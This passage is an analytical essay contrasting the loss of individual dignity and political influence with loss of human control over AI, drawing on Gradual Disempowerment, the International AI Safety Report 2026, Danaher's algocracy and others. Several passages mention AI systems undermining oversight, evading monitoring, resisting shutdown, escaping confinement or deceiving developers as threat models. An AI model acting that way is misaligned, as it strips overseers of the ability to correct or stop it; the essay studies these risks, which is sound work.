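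Losing influence can also cause people to lose income. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century when they could have bought them off. They argue that nobody would have believed the offer, because a ruler who promises payments during a riot can cancel them once it ends, whereas people with votes can defend what they have won. The people of the managed society have no votes with which to defend their income, and if machines do all the work, they can't strike either.

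Sen's work on famine supports the same conclusion. He observed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine, whereas China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions while officials hid the failed harvests. He argues that rulers don't go hungry themselves, so without elections and newspapers they have too little reason to act. He admits that democracy has done much less to reduce ordinary undernourishment, for instance in India.

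Alaska comes closest to a real system of equal shares. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident the same yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators have mostly paid less than the old formula would give. Voting gave Alaskans a way to defend their equal share, and the dividend became a major election issue, but they didn't get the formula back.

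Even a small yearly risk can wipe out the advantage of B. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that whoever maintains the system will cut everyone's income from 20 to 5 for good. The expected income after *t* years is

5 + 15 × 0.95^*t*

which drops below society A's 10 after 22 years. This is a strong practical reason to keep control, and it is entirely about income. Someone who cares about nothing except living standards should still be reluctant to move to B. But it is a reason to doubt that B would stay as the example describes it. It does not explain what would be wrong with B if the payments really were safe.

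### Is dignity a concern of the comfortable?

A song in Brecht's *Threepenny Opera* includes the line "Food comes first, then morals." A family that can't pay for heating may find it hard to sympathise with a professor who worries about losing autonomy to AI. If AI could double the incomes of poor people, delaying it for the sake of dignity would leave them poorer because of other people's scruples.

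There is evidence that poor people care about dignity. When the World Bank collected the views of some 60,000 poor people in about 60 countries for *Voices of the Poor* (2000), many of them talked about powerlessness and rude, humiliating treatment by officials, as well as hunger. In 1968, some 1,300 Black refuse collectors in Memphis, many of them paid so little that they qualified for welfare, went on strike for better pay with placards that read "I AM A MAN". Most of the refugees in the employment trial in Bangladesh, who had almost nothing, turned down money so that they could keep an unpaid job. Freundt and colleagues found that men would pay more than women to choose for themselves, but that other social characteristics explained little of the variation. Their participants were choosing between lotteries online, so the finding is weak evidence about people in real hardship.

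Well-off people can also avoid many impersonal processes by hiring a lawyer or an accountant to argue with an agency, while people on benefits have to deal with whatever system the agency installs. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used averaged income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million. Even with the refunds, many of the victims wanted to know who had approved the scheme and why officials had ignored their objections, and a royal commission investigated those questions in public.

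The objection is right that the value of extra income depends on how much a person already has. Rawls allowed for this when he gave liberty priority only in societies that are rich enough. Someone with an income of 1 has a very good reason to accept 20 without a vote. Someone with 10 has a weaker reason, and someone with 200 has hardly any reason to accept 400 on the same terms. If AI makes everyone as rich as its advocates hope, nearly everyone will be in that last position, so the objection will apply to very few people.

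## How does the complaint differ from the fear of losing control of AI?

The citizens of society B gave up making decisions together for higher incomes. They lost both their say in those decisions and control of an AI system, so people who worry about either loss have reason to object. Other societies suffer only one of these losses, and some measures that prevent one make the other more likely.

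### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. Some experts think the result could be human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The report found early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, mentions evidence that AI systems sometimes use limited abilities of this kind, but distinguishes this from evidence that they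 could cause a full loss of control.

The definition covers only systems outside "anyone's" control, so a system that a single minister can stop does not meet it, whatever the system does to everyone else.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to AI systems that actively undermine oversight. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome. The Singapore document includes both, as well as gradual changes that give AI more economic, cultural and governmental influence. The wider the definition of loss of control, the closer it comes to the complaint about autonomy, which the report treats in a separate chapter. That chapter mentions that the two could be connected, because people whose own decision-making gets worse may also get worse at overseeing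 AI, though the report calls such wider effects highly speculative.

### Four cases

Collective control and individual standing can vary separately, as four invented societies show.

| What people keep | Can anyone correct or stop the AI? | Can each person contest decisions and run their own life? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Software ranks housing applications. Voters can have it removed, and applicants get reasons and an appeal. |
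| Only collective control | Yes | No | Parliament can switch off the benefits software at any time, but claimants cannot question its decisions. |
| Only daily choices | No | Yes | An AI that nobody can retire prevents wars, and leaves work, marriage and the courts to people. |
| Neither | No | No | An AI that nobody can stop assigns homes and jobs, and considers no objections. |

The benefits example resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme. Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time, and the software did what officials had set it up to do. The scheme harmed and humiliated people without any loss of control over AI.

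The managed society could belong with the benefits example or in the last row, depending on whether some ministry can still change the systems. The inhabitants might not notice the difference from day to day, but it greatly affects their prospects, because they might one day persuade or overthrow a ministry.

The peacekeeping AI is a less certain example. Robert Sparrow would say that its subjects still have a master, so they have not kept their standing. Someone who thinks dignity means being given reasons and a hearing could reply that their courts still give them both. So people can clearly lose their dignity while humanity keeps control of AI, but whether they can keep it after humanity loses control depends on what dignity requires.

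### Why institutions need people

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI system does what its users ask. In its account, the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because none of the three can function without human work and thought. A king who needs healthy soldiers has a reason to keep his subjects fed even if he despises them. This dependence is easy to overlook because rulers in every society so far have needed other people.

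A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earned money by being useful to someone else. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the United States' gross domestic product, and for more than a century around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. AI might be able to do those other tasks too. If so, wages would no longer be the main way people get money, and a strike would not stop production. Firms that insisted on human oversight of every investment would lose business to faster rivals. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that software might soon have, which would speed up their replacement.

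Until now, culture has depended on people because an idea could spread only if people repeated it. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, ideas could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

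Governments had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need also let soldiers and officials refuse orders. Arendt had already noticed that robot soldiers would remove one of these checks. AI could remove the others by producing most of the taxable income, drafting and interpreting the laws, and detecting a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or similar sources and can therefore be less attentive to its citizens.

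The economy, the state and culture can harm one another as well as correct one another's failures. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway legislators and public opinion. An attempt to fix one system can also weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people who used to fund the state come to depend on it, which gives the state economic leverage over them.

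That is a serious problem for the equal-shares case, because the payments that settle the complaint about unequal distribution could also leave people with less power over whoever pays them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this loss of power could begin before AI works alone, if people who defer heavily to their AI assistants outcompete those who work without one.

The argument probably underestimates what people can achieve by deliberate action. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. Pensioners vote, and their children would object if the money stopped. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But pensioners make up only part of any electorate, and even an oil state needs people to run its hospitals and police. These examples show that some people in some countries can keep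 their rights when they are no longer useful, but not that people would keep them if nobody were useful anywhere.

### Losing income and losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay rich, possibly through a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. The equal-shares case is a version of relative disempowerment.

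Other writers sometimes treat the two as the same. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use by the token (a fragment of text that a model processes), claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because their governments do not depend on them for revenue. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free schooling and health care. Saudis cannot vote out their government, but most live comfortably, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

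Kulveit and colleagues are inconsistent about whether relative disempowerment is bad in itself. They call an economy or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they leave aside whether it is just. By that measure, a society in which AI satisfied every wish would be perfectly aligned even if nobody had any influence, unless people wished for influence. In discussing the economy, they say that losing the power to direct resources would be an enormous loss even if living standards did not fall. In discussing culture, they say the corresponding outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but that it would leave people less able to correct harmful trends.

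Their main argument is that influence protects against losing income or supplies, which was also the practical reason for avoiding society B. That argument is about humanity as a whole, whereas the complaint about dignity is about individuals. For example, if a woman cannot get a hearing about her disability benefit, humanity's excellent long-term prospects do not make her any better off.

Cultural change makes both kinds of loss harder to detect. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that if AI gradually alters what people find meaningful, they may experience this as wanting different things, without ever feeling a loss. Consultations, boycotts and elections would then be insufficient, because they depend on people noticing the problem. This is like Winner's reverse adaptation across a whole culture. But if the people affected notice nothing, it is hard to see who could establish a loss. Kulveit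 and colleagues accept that culture largely determines what people want, and note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies. A change in what people want therefore doesn't prove that they have lost anything. It would be more worrying if they could no longer find out how their tastes had formed, or no longer met anyone who lived differently.

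### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection to this account is that it leaves out the public's reaction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using profits to lobby for less regulation, but leave out feedback that would slow the process.

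Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects that some people will come to depend on the AI industry and defend it, while others, who have lost jobs or autonomy, will organise against it. He also expects adoption to differ between countries. The European Union, with its stricter regulation and stronger social security, might absorb the shock better than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that fear of advanced AI causes an upheaval before the technology arrives, which might prevent the outcome people feared.

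This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth and uniform decline, but it is weaker against the core of the argument, because successful resistance has usually depended on a need for people that AI might remove. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios could not make films without them. The Luddites had much less, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the point about differences between countries, arguing that those that hold back may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies end up in the states with the most disempowered people.

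The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People who resist while employers and governments still need them may well succeed. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, by which point it might be too late. He also thinks redistribution could reduce the conflict. That would be welcome in most ways, but people with comfortable, equal incomes might have little reason to protest until they had lost the power to do so effectively.

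### When the loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humanity could be permanently disempowered without any disaster, while populations were large, healthy and prosperous. An estimate of existential risk that counted only disasters would therefore omit this outcome.

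They use two quantities to separate how much influence people have from whether they can get it back. *H* is people's effective influence at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). *Q* is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process, so the probability of a permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. Neither quantity comes with a method of measurement, but invented figures show why the distinction matters:

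| | Influence now (*H*) | Chance of avoiding permanent loss (*Q*) | Chance of permanent loss (1 − *Q*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A country hands most public decisions to AI for two years, under a law that reliably ends the arrangement | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| In another country people still make most decisions, but it is dismissing everyone who could take over from the software | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% |

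Someone who worries mainly about humanity's future should worry much more about the second country. Permanence matters less to someone concerned with dignity. If officials in the first country refuse to hear a man's appeal during those two years, they wrong him even if he later gets his rights back.

Sienicki and Sienicki also say that *H* does not specify how people share their influence or which decisions they can contest. A country where one family controls all the AI could therefore have the same *H* as a democracy, unless whoever measures it adds a rule about how influence is shared. This simplification is reasonable in a study of risks to humanity, but it omits most of what a republican political theorist would want to know.

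### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), describes a problem that can arise while people are still formally in charge. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He says explicitly that he does not mean AI seizing power for its own ends. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

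1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. A human storekeeper might put books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode, which wastes less space but leaves the shelves in an order that nobody can follow. Workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without it. Danaher fears that public administration could become like this. He thinks that if a program selects likely tax evaders for an audit, people should be able to examine and criticise the factors it relies on, though not every detail of the code, as well as know what it is for.

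He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Few citizens or judges could assess a complex system, so they would have to trust specialists, and the result would be rule by experts. Giving everyone a personal AI to explain other AI systems might not work either. In the chess teams of the time, which paired a person with a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. If the best partner for an AI is someone who defers to it, a personal AI will do little to help people participate.

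Danaher thinks societies face a trade-off between participation and the benefits of government algorithms. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and good design might make them less biased than officials. He does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations towards them. This seems right. Hardly anyone understands how a large city times its traffic lights, and that wrongs no one. A tax demand is different, because the recipient has a right to dispute it and cannot do so without knowing the basis for it. But much of the practical worry remains, since opacity also makes violations harder to find. Legislators who cannot tell whether a system is treating people wrongly can still switch it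 off, but they have no good way of knowing whether they should.

### Which remedies serve both concerns?

Many proposals for safer AI would do little for dignity, and the reverse is also true.

| Measure | Helps people keep control of AI? | Protects individual dignity and autonomy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small group keeps firm control of AI | Yes, while the group can keep it | No, and it may make domination worse |
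| Testing whether AI evades monitoring or resists shutdown | Yes | Only indirectly |
| A right to reasons and an appeal | Very little | Yes |
| Equal shares of AI income | No | Partly, since people can refuse bad jobs but depend on whoever pays them |
| People with real authority over critical decisions | Yes | Yes, if those affected can reach them |
| Laws and official decisions that people can understand | Yes | Yes |

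The two concerns conflict most sharply over control by a small group. Suppose a government confines the most powerful AI to one secure site, and ten officials hold the only keys. This may be a sensible way to stop a dangerous system from escaping. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems that rulers can control will not take bribes, build a following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. The ten officials could therefore govern without the soldiers and clerks whose cooperation earlier rulers needed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the owners of AI could turn economic power into political power, and warns that AI could make the moral errors of its time permanent. Its example is a hypothetical AI trained in the 1960s, when many people would not have noticed what was wrong with the system's values. A small group with obedient AI could deliberately make its own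 moral errors permanent for everyone else.

A country could give every citizen a prompt hearing about every automated decision and still be unable to stop an AI that had learned to deceive its developers. A right of appeal helps people control AI only to the extent that complaints reveal faults.

Giving people real authority over important decisions helps with both the complaint and the fear, provided that they use it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to get around limits on AI's influence. They think such limits will serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

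*Position* recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The money could support people who have lost their jobs, but a government that relied on it for revenue would be in much the same position as one that relies on oil. For the tax to protect people's influence as well as their incomes, citizens would need a right to their shares that no government could easily suspend. Such a right can be difficult to secure, as the governor's veto in Alaska shows.

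Legal liability helps in a more limited way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", so that the law can settle who is liable for what they do. This would give victims someone to sue, which is part of what Arendt found missing in rule by Nobody. The A-corp might also help AI agents control more of the economy. The paper responds that AI will become increasingly important to the economy in any case, and that protection against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political.

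The two concerns can also lead to different views of democracy. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, but they are unsure whether direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it could make the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. That risk is a good reason to limit direct votes if votes matter only as a way of keeping society on course. It is a much weaker reason if people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, because that entitlement does not depend on how well they vote.

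A government could reduce the conflict by making those who control powerful AI answer to the people subject to it. A law could set fixed terms for the ten officials who hold the keys, let a court or parliament remove them, and let ordinary people challenge what the system does to them. This might slow the officials down in an emergency, and it would not help if the AI escaped anyway. But a group that has obedient AI and no longer needs anyone's labour or taxes would have little reason to accept such a law, so people would have to get it passed while those in control still need their cooperation.
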